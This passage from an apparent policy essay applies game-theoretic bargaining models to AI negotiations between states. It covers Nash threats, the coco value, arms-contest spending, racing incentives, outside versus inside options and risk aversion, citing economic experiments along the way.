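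This model is a starting point for research rather than a forecast. It covers only two agents and assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither has private information. It also leaves out the choices of human developers, who might train their systems to be more cooperative.

### The coco value

Nash's threat solution may seem to depend on his particular bargaining rule, but with transferable utility it doesn't. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that the main rules for bargaining and arbitration all give the same answer in that case. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It splits any two-player game into two parts. If A and B are the tables of payoffs for players 1 and 2, then

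(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first part is a team game in which both players always get the same payoff, so they choose the best outcome. The second is a zero-sum game over their relative advantage. The coco value adds the best payoff in the team game to the value of the zero-sum game. In the AI example, agreement gives each party 50 in the team game, and the threats transfer 10 from party 2 to party 1, so the split is again 60/40.

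Kalai and Kalai illustrate the idea with two hot-dog sellers. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport, and the sellers share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 together if seller 2 went to the airport, and the team game splits this into $340 each. The zero-sum game is worth $100 to seller 1, which is added to seller 1's share and subtracted from seller 2's, so the coco value is $440 and $240. Seller 1 therefore earns $600 at the beach and pays seller 2 $160 to go to the airport, where seller 2 earns another $80.

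A threat does not affect the coco value if carrying it out would hurt the player making it too much. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) compares two games in which each player gets 1 if player 1 behaves normally. In the first, player 1 can reduce player 2's payoff to 0 and still get 1, so the coco value is 1.5 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2. In the second, doing so would leave player 1 with −100, so the coco value stays at 1 each. Some other methods give the same result for both games because they depend only on how much player 1 could harm player 2.

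The coco value can nonetheless leave a player worse off than if there had been no bargaining. Kalai and Kalai imagine two neighbours who share a lawn, only one of whom has a working sprinkler. Watering the lawn is worth 1 to the sprinkler's owner, net of the effort, and 5 to the neighbour. Without bargaining, the owner would water it. But the owner can threaten not to, which would leave the neighbour with 0 instead of 5. The coco value gives them 3 each, so the neighbour pays the owner 2 for watering that would have happened anyway.

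The neighbour might do better by going away and being impossible to reach. Kalai and Kalai reply that the owner could leave first, after giving a gardener irrevocable orders to water the lawn only if the neighbour pays. They also defend the equal split by arguing that people should not gain from destroying their own options. If the neighbour without a sprinkler got 5, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. This is a good argument for an arbitrator who wants people to reveal what they can do, but it is less persuasive as a forecast because the outcome still depends on who commits first.

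The same thing can happen when the players can't pay each other. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player gets 3 in the Nash equilibrium without bargaining. Player 2 can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff to 2 and player 1's to −3. Nash's solution then gives player 1 only 2.5, while player 2 gets 4.75.

In the AI example, party 2 still benefits from bargaining, because it gets 40 from the deal and would get 20 if both sides were Quiet and never negotiated. It benefits only because the total gains are large. If they were 55 instead of 100, the same threats would lead to a split of 37.5 for party 1 and 17.5 for party 2, and party 2 would be better off without negotiations. This is true whenever the total gains are between 50 and 60. Party 2 is guaranteed at least what it could secure for itself if party 1 did its worst, which is only −5 in this example.

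Negotiations over AI may also involve more than two parties, which makes threats harder to analyse because some can ally against others. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, provide axioms for a value that accounts for threats among any number of players. They note that economists have rarely applied it, partly because the existing definition is hard to compute for more than two players.

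## Paying for threat capacity and the reward for racing

In Nash's threat game, being Hostile costs a party nothing unless the talks fail. In practice, a government that wants to threaten cyberattacks has to train people to carry them out, and one that wants to withstand an export ban has to build up its own supplies. Threat capacity is the means to do well or to harm the other party if talks fail. A party pays for it before the talks and doesn't get the money back if they succeed.

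### A contest before the talks

Economists often model this spending as a contest, in which each side's chance of winning a fight depends on how much it has spent. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, places such a contest inside a bargaining problem, so that the parties' spending on arms determines their disagreement point. In a simple version, the parties spend g1 and g2 and then negotiate. If the talks fail, they fight, and party 1 wins with probability g1/(g1 + g2). The winner gets θS, where θ is the fraction of the total gains that survives the fight, and the loser gets nothing. The fallbacks are therefore

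d1 = θS × g1/(g1 + g2)

d2 = θS × g2/(g1 + g2).

These add up to θS, so an agreement saves (1 − θ)S, which the parties share equally. After paying for its threat capacity, party 1 has

(1 − θ)S/2 + θS × g1/(g1 + g2) − g1.

One more unit of spending costs party 1 one unit and improves its share by θS × g2/(g1 + g2)². It keeps spending until the two are equal. Party 2 faces the same calculation, so both spend the same amount g. The condition then becomes θS/(4g) = 1, which gives

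g = θS/4.

Suppose the total gains are 100 and a fight would destroy a fifth of them, so θ is 0.8. Each party spends 20 on threat capacity and has a fallback of 40. They split the gains 50/50, as they would have if neither had spent anything. Nobody fights, but the parties have used up 40 of the 100, and each is left with 30 instead of 50.

Neither party gains by cutting its spending alone. If party 2 spent only 5, party 1 would do best by spending 15. The fallbacks would then be 60 for party 1 and 20 for party 2, and the split would be 70/30. Party 1 would have 55 left after its spending, compared with 45 if it had also spent 5. If party 2 spent nothing, party 1 could get a 90/10 split by spending almost nothing.

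| Share of the gains that survives a fight | Spending by each party | Fallback of each party | Payoff after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 100% | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The less destructive a conflict would be, the more each side spends on threat capacity, because there is more to win if the talks fail. Two governments that expect failed talks to bring export bans and quiet cyber theft, which would leave most of the gains from AI intact, have more reason to build up threat capacity than two that expect a nuclear war. Protecting data centres from attack may have a similar side effect. It makes failed talks less harmful, but if both sides do it, each also has more to gain from being the stronger one.

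The parties also spend more when spending has a stronger effect on who wins. If party 1's chance of winning is g1^r/(g1^r + g2^r), a higher r means that a small advantage in spending improves the odds by more. Each party spends rθS/4, as long as r is no more than 2. In the example, raising r from 1 to 1.5 increases each party's spending from 20 to 30. Spending is also proportional to S if θ stays the same.

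### Four effects of AI capability

The contest counts all spending as waste, which is too pessimistic about AI spending. A better AI model can raise its owner's fallback, for instance by reducing the need for foreign technology, and lower a rival's by finding weaknesses in the rival's computer networks. It can also enlarge the total gains, perhaps by helping to design medicines that both countries can use, but it can raise the risk of an accident that harms everyone.

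The table shows how each effect would change the parties' payoffs if party 1 paid 4 for a project and the talks then succeeded.

| Effect of the project | Party 1 | Party 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises party 1's fallback by 10 | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Lowers party 2's fallback by 10 | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Raises the total gains by 10 | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| Costs each side 5 in expected harm | −9 | −5 | −14 |

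Only the changes in fallbacks give party 1 a bargaining reason to race, and what it gains from them comes from party 2. Enlarging the total gains is worthwhile in itself, but party 1 has to share the benefit. If the project that enlarges them cost 6, party 1 would turn it down, even though it would leave the two parties better off by 4 in total. Bargaining can therefore lead to too little useful research as well as too much threat capacity.

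A risk shared by both parties does not reward party 1, but it may not discourage party 1 enough. If the danger arises during development, party 1 ignores the harm to party 2. If the danger arises only when talks fail, it does not change the split, as with the shared catastrophe considered earlier.

Most real projects would have several of these effects. Suppose that a new AI system costs 4, adds 6 to the total gains, raises its owner's fallback by 5, lowers the rival's by 5, and causes expected harm of 2 to each side. If only party 1 builds one, its share rises by 8, so it gains 2 after the cost and the harm, while party 2 loses 4. If both build one and the effects add up, the changes in the fallbacks cancel out and each party is 2 worse off than if neither had built one. But a party that stopped alone would lose 4 instead of 2, so both continue.

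Here the parties race only for the bargaining reward. If the systems did not change the fallbacks, party 1 would lose a net 3 by building one, and neither party would build one.

A race is wasteful when the money spent on it and the harm expected from it together exceed what it adds to the total gains. If each system added 10 to the total gains instead of 6, the same race would leave both parties 2 better off than if neither had built anything. The bargaining reward doesn't make every race wasteful, so people who expect AI to produce enormous benefits and little danger can accept the bargaining argument and still favour going fast.

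### Racing to win outright

A state might also race because it expects the winner to take everything, leaving nothing to bargain over. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the winner of a race for a technology such as advanced AI could gain power so suddenly that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as a negotiated division.

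In their model, two states with different research capabilities each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that the state could deploy the technology without a disaster. Each unit of safety lowers the state's performance in the race by one unit. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures the enmity between them. The better performer is more likely to win, and the decisiveness of the race determines how much more likely. A weaker state often wins by luck when decisiveness is low, while even a tiny advantage in performance almost guarantees victory when it is very high.

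More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. Suppose also that both states know each other's capabilities and that the leader chooses a safety level of s. The follower gets (1 − η)s if it loses, so it is willing to cut its own safety as low as (1 − η)s to win. To stay ahead, the leader needs a capability lead of at least ηs, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by η, or at 1 if the lead is bigger than η. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 results in a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 in a 90 percent chance.

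This is why revealing capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart in capability have less reason to compete, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below that. States that don't know their own capabilities never create more risk than states that know only their own.

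The danger also grows if the loser's work can cause a disaster. Each state then gives up just as much by slowing down but has less influence over the overall risk. If both projects contribute equally to the risk, η is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, the formula implies that safety falls by as much as 45 percent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are somewhat more optimistic about followers in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, a follower that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

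History provides examples of both effects of openness. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own programme and put a satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between the 1970s and 1990 without setting off a race. But secrecy about Soviet missiles encouraged a race, because American officials wrongly believed they were far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, but each case has other possible explanations.

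They suggest that decisiveness is low when nobody is sure how to build a technology and high when the technology improves on an existing one. If so, AI races could be fairly decisive while progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods, and publishing evidence that two rivals are nearly level could be risky.

### Telling the two motives apart

In the simple contest, an observer cannot infer a party's motive from how much it spends. A party certain to fight would have the same payoff as one that expected to bargain, minus the fixed amount (1 − θ)S/2. Subtracting a fixed amount does not change the best amount to spend, so both would spend 20 in the example.

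Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, obtain different predictions by adding a running cost of fighting, which the parties pay only if they fight. States would buy military hardware in advance, for example, but would need further resources to wage a war. In one version of the model with a prize of 100, two equally strong parties each invest 12.5 in advance, whether they expect to bargain or to fight. If party 1's effort is twice as effective as party 2's, the predictions diverge:

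| What the parties expect | Party 1 invests | Party 2 invests | Party 1's share or chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| To bargain | 11.1 | 11.1 | 67% |
| To fight | 12.8 | 3.2 | 80% |

In a bargain, raising a party's chance of winning a fight by one percentage point increases its share by the same amount whether it is strong or weak, so both parties have the same reason to invest. In an actual fight, however, party 2 has only a 20 percent chance of winning, and the running costs would use up 80 percent of its expected winnings, so it invests little in advance.

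A follower that keeps investing almost as much as the leader, with little hope of overtaking it, may be trying to get better terms in bargaining over the gains from AI. If followers cut back sharply as the leader pulls away, they probably expect the winner to take everything. This is only a rough test, because a follower might invest heavily because AI is useful at home, or invest little because it can't afford more.

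A better test of why a party is racing would be to offer it an enforceable share of the gains that no longer depended on its capability. A party racing only to improve its share would then have no reason to continue, while one racing to win would refuse unless the offer was worth at least as much as its chance of victory. Secrecy is less informative, because a bargainer could have reason either to show off its capabilities or to hide them. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier models in which states hide their arms to get better terms.

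A party that is strong enough may prefer to fight. If party 1's effort is three times as effective as party 2's, Schaller and Skaperdas' formulas give party 1 about 73 from committing to a fight in advance and 66 from bargaining, after all costs. Party 2 barely arms if it knows it will have to fight a much stronger opponent, which saves party 1 money and improves its odds of winning. But these figures hold only if fighting leaves the prize intact. If a fight destroyed a fifth of it, party 1 would get about 58 from fighting and 62 from bargaining.

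Experiments have produced mixed results on whether unequal power leads to conflict. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that unequal power led to conflict when players made their own demands, but not when the experiment provided a mediator's proposal. *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining* (2013) reports that players demanded more when they were more likely to win a fight, which gives players a reason to invest in threat capacity. In the same experiment, greater inequality did not lead to more fights.

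### Experiments on arming before bargaining

In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues tested how much people spend on arms when they can choose. They paired up 108 students to divide 100 experimental dollars in each round of a game. The students first bought up to five units of arms at 10 experimental dollars each, saw each other's purchases, and then chose whether to split the money or fight. If both chose to split, each received a share of the money equal to their share of the arms, and had to keep paying for those arms in every round. If either chose to fight, a computer picked the winner, and each student's chance of winning equaled their share of the arms. The winner received all the money left after the fight, both in that round and in every later one, and neither student paid for arms again.

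When a fight destroyed only 10, the students bought 3.85 units on average and chose to fight 72 percent of the time. When it destroyed 10 for every unit the pair had bought, they bought 3.03 units on average and chose to fight 38 percent of the time. Less destructive conflict led to more arming, as the contest model predicts, but the gap was smaller than the one predicted for this game, which was five units versus two.

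Even in the more peaceful version, a pair with average purchases would have spent about 61 of the 100 in each round to avoid fighting. Smith and colleagues counted any overall loss in a match as zero, which gave the students some protection from their mistakes and may have encouraged fighting, especially in further versions where arms cost 30 each.

Arming can also shrink the gains by using resources that could have produced something. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, gave 107 students units to divide between defence and a shared pie. The students in each pair then made demands and could concede if the demands clashed. If neither conceded, one player won the whole pie in a random draw, with odds that depended on defence spending.

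Students who each started with five units spent about 3.3 on defence, close to the three that theory predicted for the basic contest. The experiment added one unit to what each pair had left, so a pair that spent nothing on defence would have had 11 units to share. The average pair had about 4.4. Students spent almost the same amount when defence spending had more effect on who won, although theory predicted an increase from three units to four.

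In the basic contest, when one player started with seven units and the other with three, the richer player spent 4.4 units on defence and the poorer one 2.1. Theory predicted three each. Unequal spending may therefore reflect unequal budgets, which makes it harder to infer a government's motive from what it spends. Across all versions, the students settled without a draw in 40 percent of the periods, although theory predicted that risk-neutral players would never settle. Clarke and Sopher couldn't determine whether the students were being generous or avoiding risk.

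Other experiments suggest that people can limit both conflict and the advantage of the stronger bargainer. *Side-payments and the costs of conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) tested what happens when one player can offer the other a payment to avoid a contest. Binding offers reduced conflict, but 30 percent of the players who received one rejected it, although in theory they would accept terms strongly favouring the proposer. A government that relies on the bargaining formula might therefore overestimate how much it can extract. In an experiment by Abbink (2019), trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely but did not necessarily prevent costly arms races. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's stockpiles, which is another reason to doubt that openness always helps.

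An armed peace may also become less attractive the longer it is likely to last. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had 72 students choose between splitting a prize of 100 and fighting over it. Each student had to pay a fixed 30 for arms in the first round, and if they split the prize, both had to keep paying in every later round. A fight destroyed 30 in the first round, but the winner kept the whole prize from then on and stopped paying for arms.

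With no chance of further rounds, students could each expect 20 from splitting and 5 from fighting, and they chose to fight 27 percent of the time. With a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, they could each expect 80 from splitting and 155 from fighting, and they chose to fight 66 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance of continuing, they chose to fight 63 percent of the time.

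A state that expected to pay for parity in AI for decades might likewise prefer a single attempt to end the competition. But in the experiment, fights between students permanently removed the loser and destroyed only a small part of the prize. A fight between nuclear powers would probably destroy much more and not remove the loser permanently, so the experiment is more relevant to companies that could drive a rival out of the market.

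## Outside options and which investments change the split

How much a better fallback improves a party's terms depends on whether the party must leave the talks to get it. Earlier examples left out this distinction, so raising a fallback by 10 always improved the terms by 5. An outside option, such as a job offer, is available only to a party that leaves the talks for good. A worker who expects to settle at a wage of 50 gains nothing from an offer of 30, because her employer knows she would rather stay. If the offer is 60, the employer must match it or lose her. An inside option is what a party receives while the dispute continues, and it affects the terms even when it is small.

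### Leaving and waiting

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed bargaining in which two parties take turns proposing a division and every refusal delays the deal. Suppose they are dividing 100 and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent. A party that refuses an offer makes the next one, a round later, so the current proposer has to offer it 90 percent of a proposer's share. If the proposer gets x, then x + 0.9x = 100, which gives a split of about 52.6/47.4, and the parties agree at once. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and two equally patient parties split the gains 50/50.

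Now suppose party 1 can leave for an outside option worth 30. Party 2 can ignore a threat to leave, since party 1 would get about 50 by staying. If the outside option is worth 60, party 2 has to offer 60 but no more. This is the outside option principle. To apply it to Nash's solution, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, first work out the bargain without the outside options, then check whether either party would do better by leaving. If one would, it gets the value of its outside option and the other party gets the rest. If both would, there is no deal.

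In the formula, a party's inside option is its fallback. The table shows what happens if party 1 has an alternative, party 2 has none, and both are patient.

| Value of party 1's alternative | Split if party 1 must leave to get it | Split if party 1 gets it during the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50/50 | 65/35 |
| 45 | 50/50 | 72.5/27.5 |
| 60 | 60/40 | 80/20 |

A house sale can involve both inside and outside options. In a model from *Inside Options* (Muthoo 1999), the seller benefits from the house for as long as she owns it. Suppose keeping it forever is worth 200,000 to her and 300,000 to the buyer. If they are equally patient, the price is 250,000. A rival buyer's offer of 220,000 does not change the price, although it is better for her than keeping the house. An offer of 270,000 raises the price to that amount.

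Talks can also collapse without either party choosing to end them, perhaps because of an election or a military incident. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that fear of a collapse can push parties towards Nash's solution just as impatience can. What a party would get after a collapse counts as a fallback, and it counts for more when a collapse is more likely. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's formula multiplies the payoff after a collapse by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the yearly risk of collapse and ρ is the yearly rate at which a party discounts the future. With a risk of 10 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, an alternative worth 30 to party 1 counts as 20, and the split is 60/40. The same alternative would have no effect if party 1 could get it only by choosing to leave.

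This changes which investments are worth making. Party 1 gains nothing by raising its outside option from 30 to 45, or by destroying party 2's outside option of 30. But once party 1's outside option is better than the bargain, each extra unit earns it a whole unit instead of half. Where AI capability provides only an outside option, the principle removes the reward for small improvements and doubles the reward for extending a lead already large enough to make leaving attractive.

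### Which AI investments shift the split

A domestic chip supply is mostly an inside option, because a country can use its own chips while it argues about access to foreign ones. The same is true of revenue that keeps coming in during an impasse, such as a developer's income from customers who don't depend on the deal. If the chip supply would be worth 30 over an endless dispute, it moves the split from 50/50 to 65/35 in the country's favor.

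The split depends heavily on how long the supply lasts. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a stockpile that provided the same benefits for only two years would be worth about 3, and the split would be roughly 51/49. A government that expected AI to change everything within a few years would discount more heavily, and at 30 percent a year the same stockpile would be worth about 14 of the 30.

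The effect on the split also depends on whether the supply would still be useful after a deal. Suppose a chip plant is worth 10 with or without an agreement. It raises both the total gains and its owner's fallback by 10, so the owner keeps the whole 10 and the other party loses nothing. If a deal would instead reopen trade and make the plant redundant, the plant raises only the fallback, and the owner gains 5 at the other party's expense. Most plants would probably lose some but not all of their value after a deal.

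A unilateral dash for advanced AI is harder to classify. In the earlier example of a leader that expects to become dominant, the fallbacks were 70 and 0 and the split was 85/15. That split is right if the leader can race and negotiate at the same time. But suppose that starting the dash would end the talks for good, and that until then the two sides would continue the ordinary race, with payoffs of 30 and 10. Without the dash, they would agree to split the gains 60/40. If the dash were worth 70 to the leader, it would be an outside option that moved the split to 70/30. If it were worth 55, the split would stay at 60/40.

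The effect of being able to harm the other side also depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose an export ban during the talks costs party 2 the equivalent of 20 and party 1 the equivalent of 5. The formula then gives 57.5 to party 1. A ban that would start only after party 2 walked out lowers party 2's outside option, which doesn't change the split if party 2 preferred to stay anyway. It could still change the split if the talks might collapse by accident.

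Even when the harm happens during the talks, theory doesn't settle how much it changes the split. Rubinstein found that if each party loses a fixed amount with every round of delay, a party that moves first and loses less per round gets everything. A sender could then win the whole 100 with a ban that hurt the target slightly more each month than it hurt the sender. This result is too extreme to apply literally, because it assumes that small differences in losses can add up without limit. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* models parties whose actions determine what both receive during the dispute. If the parties are patient enough, many outcomes are possible, including long delays, even when both are rational and know everything about each other. Abreu and Pearce's model narrows these outcomes, but only with enforceable contracts.

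| Investment | When it pays off | Effect on the split |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips, independent revenue | During the dispute | Shifts it, unless equally useful after a deal |
| Alliance with a third party | Usually after leaving | Sets a floor |
| Unilateral dash for advanced AI | During the dispute or after leaving | Ambiguous |
| Means to harm the other side during talks | During the dispute | Shifts it, by an uncertain amount |

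### Threats by coalitions

An alliance sets a floor rather than shifting the split because its members would have to give up the wider deal to form it. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) extends Nash's solution to any number of parties, some of whom could make a separate deal. The extended solution maximizes the same product as Nash's, without subtracting a group's threat from anyone's payoff, but it excludes any division that a smaller group would reject because all its members could do better by making a separate deal.

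In one of their examples, scaled up here, three countries can share 100 if they all cooperate. Countries A and B could make 80 without C, and no other pair could make anything. With no threats, each country would get 33.3. But A and B could get 40 each from their own alliance, so they would reject equal shares. If those 40s counted as fallbacks, the three countries would share only the remaining 20, and C would end up with less than 7.

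In Ray and Vohra's solution, C gets 30. The alliance needs both A and B, so giving one of them 40 is enough to keep it from forming. The split is either 40/30/30 or 30/40/30, and the theory does not determine which. C therefore has a reason to win over one of them, while A and B have a reason to commit to each other first. As a single bloc with an outside option of 80, they would leave C with 20. If their alliance were worth only 60, it would give them 30 each and would not affect the split.

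The result depends on a condition that Ray and Vohra add to Nash's axioms. If the parties would choose one division over another, it must be possible to scale up everyone's payoffs in both divisions, with the threats unchanged, without changing that choice. Subtracting threats can violate this condition. Suppose an alliance's threat takes 1 off the payoffs of A and B, and the options for A, B and C are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). After the subtraction, the payoffs in each option multiply to 4, so the options tie. If all the original payoffs double and the threat stays the same, the products become 50 and 72, which breaks the tie in favor of the second option. Scaling up the payoffs by any other amount would also favor the second option.

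Ray and Vohra are more flexible about what one party can get by going off alone. Their axioms let this payoff be either a fallback or a constraint, depending on whether it differs from what that party gets when nobody has made any arrangement. So the axioms don't rule out the 65/35 split for a single country with a good alternative.

Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), groups of three players bargained freely. More powerful players earned more only when there was a credible threat that a smaller coalition would form and exclude someone. Even then, payoffs were much more equal than theory predicted, apparently because the players cared about fairness.

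### Where the principle is fragile

The principle depends on who can leave and when. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. If a party can leave as soon as its own offer is refused, it can present that offer as final. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that such threats succeed in some equilibria and fail in others. *Opting Out* (Sloof 2005) tested the effect of this timing. In theory, first proposers should get significantly more when they can leave after a refusal, and the results matched this prediction once Sloof allowed for the many participants who disliked unequal outcomes. A government that could start a dash as soon as its rival refused its offer might therefore have more leverage than the principle suggests.

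Another difficulty arises when a seller can deal with either of two buyers, the case studied in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2026). Suppose a chip supplier could sell to one AI company that values its output at 100 or another that values it at 30. The principle predicts a price of 50, because the second company would pay at most 30. Abreu and Manea show that patient parties could settle on any price from 50 to 100, and that costly delays are possible. Some of these outcomes rely on strange behaviour, such as a seller approaching a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. The principle holds again if the seller never does this and failed talks with a buyer don't greatly increase that buyer's relative chance of trading later.

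### Evidence from experiments and wages

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, compared two ways of treating an outside option. Under the conventional method, which they called "split-the-difference", each party gets its outside option plus half of what remains. Their own prediction was "deal-me-out", in which an outside option matters only if a party would take it. If only one party has an outside option, worth 30 out of 100, that party gets 65 under split-the-difference and 50 under deal-me-out. Deal-me-out performed well compared with split-the-difference. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, later adapted both methods to informal deals that people may be tempted to break, and a version of deal-me-out again clearly performed best.

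Not every experiment supports the theory. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that talks would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theoretical predictions, and bargaining often wasted some of the gains. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where theory predicted larger differences, so the theory may be better at predicting which changes matter than at predicting the final terms.

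People also respond weakly to fallbacks that should clearly affect the split. In another laboratory experiment, players bargained with changing opponents, and both players' disagreement payoffs varied at random from game to game and were known to everyone. Players responded only about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. The result held in early and late rounds, in free-form bargaining and Nash's demand game, and at moderately higher stakes. Standard expected-utility models could not explain it, but a concern for fairness or the pull of obvious divisions such as 50/50 might.

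If governments behaved like these players, much of the reward for building threat capacity would disappear. The earlier project that cost 4 and raised its owner's fallback by 10 would lose 1.5 instead of making a profit of 1.

Wage data suggest an even weaker effect. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. If unemployment is a worker's fallback, more generous benefits should raise wages even for people who never lose their jobs. The standard Nash model predicts that wages rise by $0.24 to $0.48 for every extra dollar of benefits. They estimate a rise of less than $0.01, and their data rule out one of more than $0.03.

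The reforms of 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001 raised benefits for some workers but not others, depending on their previous pay. The 1985 reform raised some workers' benefits by as much as 28 percent. In a 2018 version of the study, Jäger and colleagues compared wage growth among workers whose benefits rose with wage growth among those whose benefits stayed the same. Austria is a good place for this test because people who quit can also claim benefits after 28 days, so the reforms reduced the income workers would lose by leaving a job. Survey evidence indicates that Austrian workers have a fairly accurate idea of what they would receive. Wages did not respond even among people who had recently been unemployed or who faced the longest spells without work.

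The outside option principle offers a natural explanation. Most workers would rather keep their job than live on benefits, so a slight rise in benefits doesn't make their threat to quit credible. Jäger and colleagues see promise in a related model by the economists Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker's credible threat is to prolong the talks rather than end them. But employers might set many wages without bargaining, in which case the study is weak evidence about how bargaining works.

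### How far this applies to states

The Austrian result probably understates how much fallbacks matter in bargaining between governments. A worker has to give up the job to collect unemployment benefits, whereas a state can run its own data centres, sell AI services and recruit researchers throughout a dispute. Many of its alternatives to a deal are therefore inside options, which the principle gives little reason to dismiss.

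States also rarely leave talks for good. This may matter less than it seems, because a party that can come back must still decide whether leaving is worthwhile. In the model in *On the Strategic Role of Outside Options in Bilateral Bargaining* (Muthoo 1995), one party can leave temporarily to look for a better alternative, and the outcome is the same whether or not it may return. But the model concerns a search for another deal. A state that left to race could come back with a larger lead, and the two sides would then bargain over different terms.

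The laboratory evidence is harder to apply to states. Governments have specialists to work out what each side could do without a deal, so they should respond more strongly to those alternatives than students do. But leaders have to defend an agreement at home, and a cabinet may find a lopsided one as hard to accept as a player in a laboratory does. Halving the formula's prediction is a reasonable way to check whether an argument depends on a strong response, but these experiments can't establish the right figure for states.

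The rules of the talks can also turn an inside option into an outside one. If two governments agreed to halt their most advanced training runs while they negotiated, the leader would have to break off the talks before it could race. In the earlier example, this would cut the leader's share from 85 to 70. The follower therefore has a reason to ask for a halt before discussing anything else, and the leader has a reason to refuse even if it expects the talks to succeed.

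## Risk aversion as a bargaining disadvantage

The formula for dividing money leaves out attitudes to risk. A party is risk averse if it would accept a sure payment below a gamble's average payoff to avoid the gamble. Economists represent this with a utility function that gets flatter as the payoff rises. If a party's utility is √x for a payoff of x, a coin toss between 0 and 100 gives it an average utility of 5, the same as a certain 25. It would swap the coin toss for any sure payment above 25. A risk-neutral party, whose utility is x, would want at least 50.

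In 1981 Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that when one party becomes more risk averse, Nash's solution gives that party less and its opponent more. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the theorem and examines how far it extends.

Suppose party 1 has utility √x, party 2 is risk neutral, and both get nothing if they fail to divide 100. Nash's solution maximizes

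√x × (100 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − x = 2x, so party 1 gets 33.3 and party 2 gets 66.7. If both parties had utility √x, or both were risk neutral, they would get 50 each.

A decent fallback protects party 1 from most of this loss. If party 1 were sure of getting 20 without a deal, and party 2 would still get nothing, party 1's share of a deal would be 55.6, not far below the 60 that a risk-neutral party would get with the same fallback. The fallback adds 22 to party 1's share, but would add only 10 to a risk-neutral party's. In this example, risk aversion more than doubles both party 1's gain from building a fallback and party 2's gain from destroying it.

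Existing wealth also protects a party from the disadvantage of risk aversion. If party 1 had no fallback but already had 300, and its utility were the square root of its total wealth, it would get 49 out of 100.

### Zeuthen's comparison of risks

In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described a bargaining process that explains why caution is a disadvantage. Each party works out the highest risk of a breakdown it would accept rather than agree to the other's offer. The party with the lower limit makes the next concession.

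Suppose party 1 demands 50 and party 2 offers it 40. Party 1's utility is 7.07 if it gets 50 and 6.32 if it gets 40, so it will hold out only if the chance of a breakdown is below 10.6 percent. Party 2 would keep 60 if party 1 accepted its offer and 50 if it met party 1's demand, so it can tolerate a 16.7 percent chance of a breakdown. Party 1 concedes because it can tolerate less risk. If party 1 were risk neutral, it could tolerate a 20 percent chance, and party 2 would have to concede.

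The party willing to accept less risk is always the one whose proposal has the smaller Nash product, so these concessions lead to Nash's solution. At a 50/50 split, party 1 would accept a 1 percent chance of losing everything to gain one more unit, and party 2 would accept a 2 percent chance. At 33.3/66.7, both would accept 1.5 percent, so neither can push the other to concede more.

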